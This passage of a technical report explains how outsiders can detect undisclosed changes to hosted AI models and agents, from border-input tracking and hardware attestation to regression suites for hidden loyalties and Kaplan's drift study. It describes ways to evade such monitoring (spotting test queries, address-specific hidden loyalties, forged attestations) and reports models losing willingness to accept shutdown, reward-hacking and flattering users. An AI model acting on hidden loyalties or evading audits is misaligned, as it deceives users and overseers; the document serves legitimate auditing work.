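Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is a problem for users who choose such models for their inspectable weights, because the host may be running something else. OpenAI had no suspected changes, which is mildly reassuring about its pinned models. DeepSeek also had none, but that result is based on about a month of data from one endpoint.

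In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. An outsider could therefore detect a probable change but could not get an explanation, even from the suppliers that replied.

The method also depends on suppliers returning log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through the model marketplace OpenRouter did.

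### Border Input Tracking

Chauvin and colleagues developed Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, for suppliers that return only text. A border input is a prompt after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely to come next. To find such prompts, the researchers send many short random inputs, three times each, with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. If a prompt still produces different answers, the top tokens are probably so close that rounding errors and other noise determine which one is chosen.

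The reason a tiny change in the weights upsets such a tie lies in how a model turns its scores for each token, called logits, into probabilities. With two leading tokens whose logits differ by d, at temperature T, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the two tokens are tied (d = 0), each appears half the time at any temperature. If fine-tuning raises d to 0.05, the first token's share at a temperature of 1 rises only to about 51%, which a tester would need thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%. On an ordinary prompt, where the first token already led by 2, the same increase would have no visible effect at low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change in the weights becomes easy to detect on a tied prompt and nearly impossible to detect on any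 other.

The researchers sample each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. For each later check, they send five border inputs three times each and measure how far the answers have moved from that mix. On altered copies of nine small models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored 0.61 on the same budget and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT is nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking and doesn't need any probabilities from the supplier.

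The team found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method can't work where a supplier hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token the model wrote. The researchers also followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice of a change on January 29, 2026, when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. A customer who missed the notice would have kept using the old name while getting answers from the new model.

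### What an alarm means

Neither detector can show what changed. A new system prompt, a planted loyalty, a compressed copy of the model and a new batch of chips can all produce the same alarm. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Infrastructure faults can also do harm. Chauvin and colleagues recall that in 2025 such faults degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The sensible response to an alarm is to ask the supplier about it and rerun tests of the model's behavior.

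The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a change that affects only certain requests may never affect the monitoring query. The covert limits on Claude Fable 5, for example, depended on the subject of the request, so the letter "x" would not have triggered them. A supplier could also recognise the monitoring queries and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That seems right for a company cutting costs, but less so for someone who has deliberately hidden a loyalty in the model. A tester can make evasion harder by using border inputs that only the tester knows and mixing them into ordinary traffic.

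These detectors are most useful between announced updates. After an announced update, the tester expects an alarm and has to record a new baseline. Any loyalty that came with the update will be part of that baseline, so it will look normal in later tests.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

To check that an endpoint serves the model it advertises, and not just that it hasn't changed since last week, a tester needs a trusted copy of that model. For open-weight models, the published weights will do, but the comparison can still be wrong. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced small models with quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Model equality testing detected the swap less than 20% of the time. It could also report a swap when the weights were the same, because different software for running them can produce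 noticeably different text, even at a reputable host.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at which tools an agent picks. They give a model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several calendar tools that would do the job equally well. Models tend to favor different tools. To compare two models, the researchers repeat 20 such tasks 50 times each and add up the squared differences between the models' choice rates. Their test, AgentProv, told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. When a host had only added its own system prompt, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for model equality testing.

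AgentProv is therefore good at detecting when a host has swapped the weights, but poor at detecting changed instructions. A system prompt favouring Harbor could go unnoticed if the agent kept choosing calendar tools as before. The method is also weaker for closed models, where the only trusted copy is the supplier's official service. A tester can use that copy to catch a reseller that substitutes another model, but if the supplier itself replaces the model everywhere, the tester has nothing independent to compare it with.

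A cheating host may replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. Across 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But tests like this cover only the answers the tester receives, so if a supplier sends a special version to one customer, an auditor with a different account will never see it.

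### Hashes and signatures

Someone who has the weights on their own disk can identify them exactly. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If an auditor publishes the fingerprint of the weights it tested, the office can compute the fingerprint of its own copy and compare the two.

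The hash confirms that two files are the same, but not who made them. To show where a file came from, the supplier uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the hash, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature means the holder of the secret key approved that file. The file may still be unsafe, because the supplier could unknowingly sign weights that an employee had tampered with.

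For an agent, the supplier should sign a list of hashes that covers the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the settings. Otherwise the office might verify the weights but miss a new line in the prompt. A quantized copy has its own hash, so the auditor needs to test the copy people will run. The list cannot cover tools that rank sellers on a remote server, because the ranking can change from one minute to the next.

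### Hardware attestation

A suitable processor can hash a file on the supplier's computer, where the office can't do so itself. In hardware attestation, the chip maker builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The office's device sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes and that number with its key and returns them. The random number stops the supplier from replaying an old report. The device checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, compares the hashes with the published ones and encrypts its request so that only the attested machine can read it.

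The chip has to measure the weights and the standing instructions as well as the program that runs them. If the report covers only the program, the supplier can load any model into it and still pass the check. Attestation doesn't require the supplier to publish its weights, because the hash doesn't reveal them. But a hash is of little use to the office unless someone it trusts has examined the file with that hash.

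The office must also trust the chip and the people with physical access to it, who in this case work for the supplier. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys and forge attestations. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against accidents and network intruders but weaker evidence against a determined supplier, although a large supplier would have to tamper with many machines and keep everyone involved quiet.

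Cryptographers are trying to remove the need to trust the hardware by proving mathematically that a given model produced a given answer. Chauvin and colleagues describe one such system, zkLLM, which takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for ordinary use. Another method, TOPLOC, requires much less computation but still needs the supplier's cooperation.

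### Public transparency logs

A dishonest supplier could give the auditor one version and the office another, and publish the correct hash and a valid signature for each. A transparency log, a public list where the supplier can add entries but can't change or remove them, makes this hard to hide. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. Anyone can confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry by checking about 20 hashes.

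Suppose the office's software sends orders only to machines that attest to running a version in the log. If the supplier wants to give this one office a version that favours Harbor, it has two obvious options. If it leaves the version out of the log, the office's software refuses to connect. If it adds the version, auditors see an entry that matches no announced update and can demand to examine it.

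The supplier might try to get round this by showing the office a different copy of the log. To guard against that, users and independent monitors compare the final hashes they have received. Copies with different contents have different final hashes, and the supplier can't easily deny a mismatch because it signs each hash.

Browser makers adopted logs of this kind in the 2010s to expose fraudulent website certificates. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which applies the idea to AI. Apple devices send requests only to servers that attest to running publicly logged software. An auditor of a purchasing agent could ask for the same arrangement, covering the model's weights and system prompt.

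A log can't expose a version that treats one customer differently if everyone receives the same file. The supplier or an intruder could train the model to favour Harbor only when the delivery address belongs to a particular office. Every hash would match, and every user would have the same entry in the log. The log would still guarantee that the auditor has the file containing the hidden rule and can look for it.

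### Proofs about the training run

Hashes and logs identify the finished model but do not show how the supplier made it. A proof about training would connect the weights to the data that produced them. Before training, the supplier publishes hashes of the data, the code and the random seed. During training, it saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. An auditor later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. They seldom match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

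Spot checks work best when much of the training record is false. If an auditor repeats 5% of the run and someone added fake reviews in a single stretch, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore added a check that needs less computation and can cover the whole run. A model tends to predict text a little better just after training on it, so successive checkpoints give some evidence of whether the model was trained on the listed data at that point. They demonstrated their methods on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, a small fraction of the size of a current commercial model.

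Another approach produces a mathematical proof of every training step without revealing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove, so proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, even for a network this small.

Proving how an update was trained may be more realistic than proving a whole training run. If the log contains the July version of the purchasing agent, a proof could start from those weights and cover only the extra training that produced the September version. This would rule out an undisclosed final round of training on Harbor's behalf, which neither a signature nor an attestation can do. Someone would still have to inspect the disclosed data for signs of a hidden aim, because a proof would confirm that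 the supplier trained on the fake reviews but not that the reviews were fake.

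## Testing the old and new versions on the same questions

Even a perfect proof of how the supplier trained an update would not show what the updated agent does with an order for paper. To find out, the office or its auditor can give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare their choices. Each task is called a probe, and a fixed set of probes that the tester runs on every new version is called a behavioral regression suite. Black-box access is enough, as long as the old version is still available or the tester saved its answers.

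### Building a suite for loyalty

The tester begins by listing situations in which the user's interests conflict with somebody else's. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, similarly recommends naming each risk before writing tests for it in fields such as clinical research. One of Zhou's six risk categories is instability, which includes new model versions that alter a product even though nobody has edited its code. None of the six covers an assistant that favours its supplier. To test for that, the tester has to find out what the supplier owns and sells, who pays it, and who competes with it or criticises it.

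The table gives five invented examples for the purchasing agent.

| Conflict | Probe | Matched control | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier owns a seller | A rival offers the same paper for less than Harbor | An unrelated seller's name in place of Harbor's | Orders placed with the dearer seller |
| The supplier sells a dearer plan | The user asks if the cheap plan covers 20 orders a month | The same question about another company's plans | Advice to upgrade |
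| The supplier competes with other agents | The user wants to move the order history to a competitor | The same move between two other companies | Unfinished moves |
| The supplier is in the news | The user wants a summary of a lawsuit against the supplier | The same lawsuit with another defendant | Damaging facts left out |
| An outsider may have influenced the model | The user wants a summary of complaints about a politician | The same complaints about a rival politician | Complaints left out or softened |

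A test suite needs many different questions about each conflict to show how widely a preference applies, and several wordings of each question to show whether the preference depends on phrasing. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinion when Willison asked whom "you" support but not when he asked whom "one" should support, so a suite with only one of those wordings would have given a misleading result.

A matched control is a copy of a probe that differs only in whose interests are at stake. If the new version overpays Harbor more often than the old one did, it may simply have become worse at comparing prices. The tester therefore sends the same order again but replaces Harbor's name with that of an unrelated seller, say Calder. An agent that is bad at comparing prices will overpay Calder too, whereas loyalty to Harbor would lead it to overpay only Harbor.

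Real names make this harder because the model may have learned in training that a certain seller delivers late, which would justify treating the two names differently. The tester can reduce this problem by stating the price, delivery record and return policy in every probe and by using several control names. Comparing the old and new versions also helps, since a reputation that both learned in training affects both sets of results.

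An offer's position on the page also affects whether an agent chooses it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored". All three models favored the top row, but their column preferences differed. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight identical products about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Telling a model to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, which also remained when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

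Allouah and colleagues also happened to test an update, in which Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved substantially between products. If a test suite had always shown Harbor in the top row, this switch would have looked like a new preference for Harbor. A tester should shuffle the offers, then use the same arrangement for both versions and for the control.

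A suite also needs tasks in which the agent acts, because a model can give good answers in a chat and still behave badly with tools. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), described in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. For the purchasing agent, the tester can build a mock shop that logs each search, shortlist and purchase. The log shows what the agent bought, so nobody has to judge whether its explanation sounds impartial. The tester should also run some orders through the supplier's real search tool, since an update may have changed how that tool ranks results without changing the model.

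Finally, the auditor should keep some probes secret from the supplier, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. This can happen by accident, for example if a published suite ends up in the training data. The auditor can publish a hash of the private set in advance to prove later that it did not pick the questions after seeing the answers. Every probe sent to a hosted model reaches the supplier's computers, so private probes lose their value with use. The auditor can slow this by mixing them with ordinary orders and replacing some after each audit. If a new version does much better on the old probes than on fresh ones of the same kind, the supplier may have trained on the old ones.

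### How the apparent asker changes the answers

A model's answers can also depend on who it infers the user to be. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to the kind of questionnaire used to measure political bias. The questions included 1,540 from Pew Research Center surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. When the prompt didn't introduce the user, all six models leaned left, as earlier studies had found.

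The researchers then took the 500 questions on which the parties differed most and varied only an opening sentence about the asker's politics. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The range rose to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The drop for individual models was 28 to 62 percentage points.

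Introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share by at most 5 points for any model. The models may have already treated a questionnaire with no introduction as an audit. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In another test, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time when the asker was not identified, 87% when the asker claimed to be progressive, and 19% when the asker claimed to be conservative.

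Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such audits partly measure how a model accommodates the person it imagines is asking. They acknowledge that a model's report about what the asker wants may not reflect what drives its answers. They also acknowledge that some models may have read the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. They have no truly neutral prompt to compare with, so they can't say how much of the original lean would remain without an imagined auditor.

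Under either explanation, both versions must receive identical introductions, because one sentence about the asker moved some results by more than most updates are likely to. Testers should also repeat the probes with several askers, such as an office manager, an employee of Harbor and a declared auditor. An update that makes the agent more eager to please could push its answers towards Harbor for one asker and away for another, leaving the average unchanged. A model may also recognise a probe as a test no matter who seems to be asking, which matters most when somebody has deliberately concealed a loyalty.

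### Telling a change from noise

Suppose an auditor writes 400 separate orders in which a rival undercuts Harbor by only 1% to 3%. Even an impartial agent will get some of these wrong. In similar tests by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product about 9% of the time when one price was only slightly lower. The July version of the purchasing agent chooses Harbor in 50 of the 400 orders (12.5%) and the September version in 70 (17.5%).

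Because models choose their words partly at random, luck may explain some of this 5-point rise. The standard error measures how much luck to expect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent probes, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With rates of 0.125 and 0.175 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rise, from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, so it only just excludes zero.

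The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At 80%, it equals 2.8 standard errors, or about 7 points here. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The test would miss a true change of exactly that size half the time, because chance would put the measured difference below the threshold. Detecting a change 80% of the time requires it to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings the total to 2.8. For a 90% chance of detection, the minimum is 1.16 times as large, as Kaplan points out.

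A suite with a minimum of 7 points can still detect a smaller change, as it did here, but it would miss a true rise of 5 points about half the time. Results that barely reach statistical significance in a small test also tend to overstate the change, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with new orders. Using 1,600 orders instead of 400 would halve the minimum to about 3.5 points.

The formula accounts only for random variation in the model's choices. To measure the noise in the whole procedure, the auditor can run a null test, which compares a version with itself. The July version handles all 400 orders twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so the measured difference should usually be within about 5 points of zero. If repeated null tests often show larger gaps, something else is changing, such as the search tool or the model supplied under the same name. The auditor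 then has to fix the problem or accept a larger minimum.

**Paired comparison** can make the test more sensitive without extra test runs. The auditor compares the two versions' choices on each order and counts the disagreements. Suppose both versions choose Harbor in the same 40 orders, only the July version does so in 10 more, and only the September version in another 30. The totals are still 50 and 70, but with just 40 disagreements the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the minimum detectable drift to 4.4. Pairing helps most when each version tends to repeat its choice on a given order, and helps little when the choice is close to a coin toss every time.

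Paraphrases can make a comparison look more precise than it is. If the auditor had written only 100 orders and worded each one four ways, the 400 results would not be independent, because an agent that misjudges an order in one wording will probably misjudge it in the others. Kaplan found that similarity among paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three. If the variance tripled in the Harbor example, the unpaired standard error would rise from 2.5 to 4.4 points and the minimum detectable difference to about 12 points.

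The remedy is to resample by order. A computer draws 100 orders at random from the 100 in the suite, allowing repeats, and includes all four wordings of each. It computes the difference between the versions, then repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences gives a confidence interval that counts each order, rather than each wording, as an independent piece of evidence.

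The auditor can now add the matched control by replacing Harbor's name with Calder's in the original 400 orders. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Dearer seller | July version | September version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 12.5% | 17.5% | +5.0 points |
| Calder, if the agent has become careless | 12.0% | 16.5% | +4.5 points |
| Calder, if the agent has become loyal to Harbor | 12.0% | 11.5% | −0.5 points |

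Subtracting Calder's change from Harbor's leaves 0.5 points for the careless agent and 5.5 for the loyal one. The subtraction makes the result much easier to interpret, but it uses four noisy rates instead of two. Without pairing, the standard error for the loyal agent rises to about 3.4 points, and the 95% interval extends from −1.2 to 12.2. Because that interval includes zero, the auditor would suspect a loyalty but would not have established one. To detect a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time, the auditor would need roughly 1,450 orders for each of the four rates, or fewer if pairing removes much of the noise.

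When a test finds no significant change, the auditor should report an equivalence bound, which shows how large a change the test could have missed. The bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval for the change. Suppose a later update moves Harbor's rate from 12.5% to 13.0%. The 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors either side of the 0.5-point change, extends from −3.4 to 4.4 points, so the bound is 4.4 points. The office can then compare the bound with the largest change it would tolerate.

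### Kaplan's study of known changes

In a study dated October 2026, Kaplan tested how well this kind of measurement works by creating changes of known strength. He used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can't. He fine-tuned copies of both on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of training answers that contained subtly harmful advice (the "dose") and keeping the rest correct. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from that of fine-tuning itself.

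Two of Kaplan's three sets of probes contain 30 questions with six paraphrases each. One tests for self-interest by checking whether the model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. The other tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without paraphrases. Another language model scored the answers.

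For the null test, each model answered every probe twice. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two rounds on self-interest typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40, about what chance would produce. In the comparisons where Kaplan broke down the noise by source, the scoring model accounted for 2% to 16% of it, so adding questions would improve precision much more than finding a better scoring model.

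On the self-interest questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. These figures differ partly because Qwen gave the good answer about 95% of the time when it reasoned, which left little room for random variation. The harmful requests were much less informative, because the smallest detectable drift there was between 11 and 23 points.

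The table shows how the share of good answers on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

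At the 75% dose, Qwen therefore moved 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with it off, although the weights were the same. With reasoning on, the equivalence bound was 2.9 points, so a careful tester could have reported that any change was small. The same copy gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Readings of the model's internal activations also changed with the dose.

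In two other experiments, Kaplan later repeated the 75% comparison without reasoning and measured shifts of 21 and 23 points. So the size of the hidden change is less certain than the original 30.4 suggests, but all three results are far larger than 1.2.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan allowed Qwen 256 tokens of reasoning, the shift at the 75% dose fell from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off. He found little sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up, as bad reasoning led to a good answer in 6 of 349 replies from this copy.

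Kaplan offers several explanations that could all be partly right. His training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training another chance to take effect. And because reasoning brings every copy close to a perfect score, differences between copies are harder to see. If the first explanation is right, a supplier that trains a model on examples with reasoning might produce a change that shows with or without reasoning, though Kaplan did not test this.

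The result is a good reason to run the purchasing agent's suite at every reasoning setting that users can choose, and with reasoning off if the supplier permits it. It also suggests that changing a setting could expose an older change in the weights. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026, users complained about quality. If an earlier update had given the model a preference that long reasoning suppressed, a change like this could also have revealed that preference.

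Kaplan also shows that a single overall score can hide a large change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the copy trained only on harmful advice showed no significant change on average (−2.6 points), but its self-interest score fell by about 18. Testers should therefore report each conflict of interest separately. But with 20 separate results and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% if the results are independent. To address this, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had moved most and reported only the new results, in which the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

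Fine-tuning on correct advice also had side effects. It did not make either model more self-interested, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen without reasoning. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they need confirmation. They do fit earlier findings that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.

The study has considerable limits. It covers two models of 8 to 9 billion weights, in chat only, and has only one training run for most doses. Results for the same unmodified model differed between servers by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest change Kaplan could detect. His check on the scoring model was limited, since he labelled only 20 of the 60 sampled replies himself and an AI assistant labelled all 60. When Qwen used up its token limit without answering, he asked again, and he suspects this hid part of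 the change. The AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests.

Kaplan did not test closed models, ordinary supplier updates or deliberately hidden changes. He also did not test loyalty to a company, because his self-interest probes concern resources for the model itself. The statistical method also applies to the purchasing agent, but an auditor has to calculate a new minimum for each suite rather than reuse the figure of 3 to 11 points.

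### Comparisons of released versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose. A changed score on a loyalty probe can likewise mislead a tester, because it may partly reflect a change in how the model follows instructions.

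Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change behind an alias. They studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories, with another model playing the user in 20-turn conversations. In October 2025 they tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for the version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and compared the results with those from August on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behaviour (such as flattery and support for delusions) outweighed good behaviour (such as disagreement and advice to seek help) by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

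Fourteen conversations per version is a small sample, and the August results came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. Kirgis and colleagues did not run a null test, but they made the same comparison for the GPT-4o alias and found roughly equal results on both dates. This works as an informal control, because a difference in procedure would probably have affected both models. The evidence that the GPT-5 alias changed for the better is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the exact ratio is weaker.

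Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same model could behave differently in the ChatGPT app and through the programming interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the programming interface as in the app and referred users to help far less often, although OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model. Automated tests nearly always use the programming interface because it is cheaper. Whoever tests the purchasing agent should therefore run at least part of the suite in the app the office uses, with the same system prompt and tools.

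Other comparisons suggest that changes between versions are common. Kaplan reports that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models but did not state how small a change the method could detect. *The Moving Target* covers three generations each of the open-source Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Over 36,000 scored answers, scores on five benchmarks of trustworthiness changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would explain. A good score for one generation is therefore weak evidence about the next. This finding can't show how often routine updates have such an effect, because they are much smaller changes than new generations.

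### What a result of zero proves

Some harmful behaviour is too rare for a suite of 400 probes. If an agent does something with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a tester has a 4% chance of seeing it in 400 trials and a 63% chance in 10,000. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 trials. If n trials produce no cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A changelog entry of "none found in 400 orders" is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%, or one order in 133. If Harbor's owner handles a million orders a month, that could be 7,500 orders.

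Anthropic estimated that the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03% of traffic, so an outsider would have needed around 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one. The outsider would then have had to notice that the answer was weaker than it should have been.

Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common takes more testing than observing it once. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. He notes that one well-known evaluation of emergent misalignment uses only eight questions. Even thousands of replies to those questions would provide only eight independent pieces of evidence about how the model answers questions in general.

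These calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of real use. If the tester has some idea of what triggers the behaviour, targeted probes are far more efficient. Suppose the agent favours Harbor only when a hospital orders more than $5,000 of supplies. Such orders might be one in 10,000, but a test suite that combines customer types with order sizes would include several. But if the agent favours Harbor only for deliveries to one office, an auditor could test 30,000 orders to other addresses and find nothing.

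## Comparing answers and token probabilities to find untested changes

Suppose the September version of the purchasing agent also writes gentler complaint letters when Harbor is the seller at fault. A suite of orders, plan questions and news summaries contains no such letters, so both versions would get the same score. A fixed suite finds only the kinds of change its writers thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes this point about the standard tests of new models. People write those tests, so they cover only risks somebody has already recognised and learned to measure.

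Model diffing means comparing two models without deciding beforehand which differences to look for. Programmers do something similar when they review only the lines that changed in a long program. A tester can compare the two versions' answers, which any user can read, or the token probabilities behind them.

### Proposing differences and testing them

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and one answer from each model to each prompt.

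In one method, a language model reads every pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose". Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and then groups the remarks by meaning, so that remarks about the same habit end up together whichever model they describe. The language model condenses each group into one hypothesis about the model that most of the remarks describe. The researchers drop any group in which that majority is below 65%.

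The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match a recognisable pattern such as table formatting. The tester doesn't need access to the internals of the two models being compared. A third model, here the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, processes their answers, and the autoencoder records which features become active. A language model then puts into words, as hypotheses, the features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Kempf and colleagues had the third model process the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

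Some hypotheses will be flukes, so the researchers tested them on 500 fresh prompts. For each prompt, a judge model received both answers in random order, without being told which model the hypothesis was about. It decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. Two of the study's five metrics come from these decisions:

frequency = prompts where the judge picked either answer / all prompts

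accuracy = prompts where it picked the model named in the hypothesis / prompts where it picked either answer

Suppose the hypothesis is that the September agent recommends Harbor more often than the July agent. If the judge picks an answer for 20 of the 500 prompts, and 18 of those answers come from the September agent, the frequency is 4% and the accuracy is 90%. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

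Earlier work combined the two numbers into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A habit that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does a habit that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for a rare but definite bias needs to distinguish between these habits.

The other three metrics concern the hypotheses themselves. Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting it would be if true and on how abstract it was. On the abstractness scale, 1 meant a hypothesis about a single punctuation mark and 5 meant one about a general way of dealing with people. The third metric, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the original 1,000 prompts. A low rate means the method often produces hypotheses that its own data do not support.

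### Results on three pairs of models

Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy trained on risky financial advice, and Gemma-2-9b-it with a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. They also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025.

| Metric | Language model compares the answers | Sparse autoencoder compares the answers |
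|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% on average | Above 87% on average |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63% on average | 72% on average |
| Frequency | Similar overall, lower on Gemma | Similar overall, higher on Gemma |
| Interestingness | Similar overall | Similar overall, slightly higher on Qwen |
| Abstraction | 3.8 to 4.3 on average | 2.4 to 3.5 on average |
| Acceptance rate | Usually higher | Usually lower |

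Both methods detected the harmful advice from the altered Qwen. The language model's hypothesis, that the copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language model detected that the copy's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder found more detail about the financial advice, such as a tendency to favor aggressive strategies and rapid growth.

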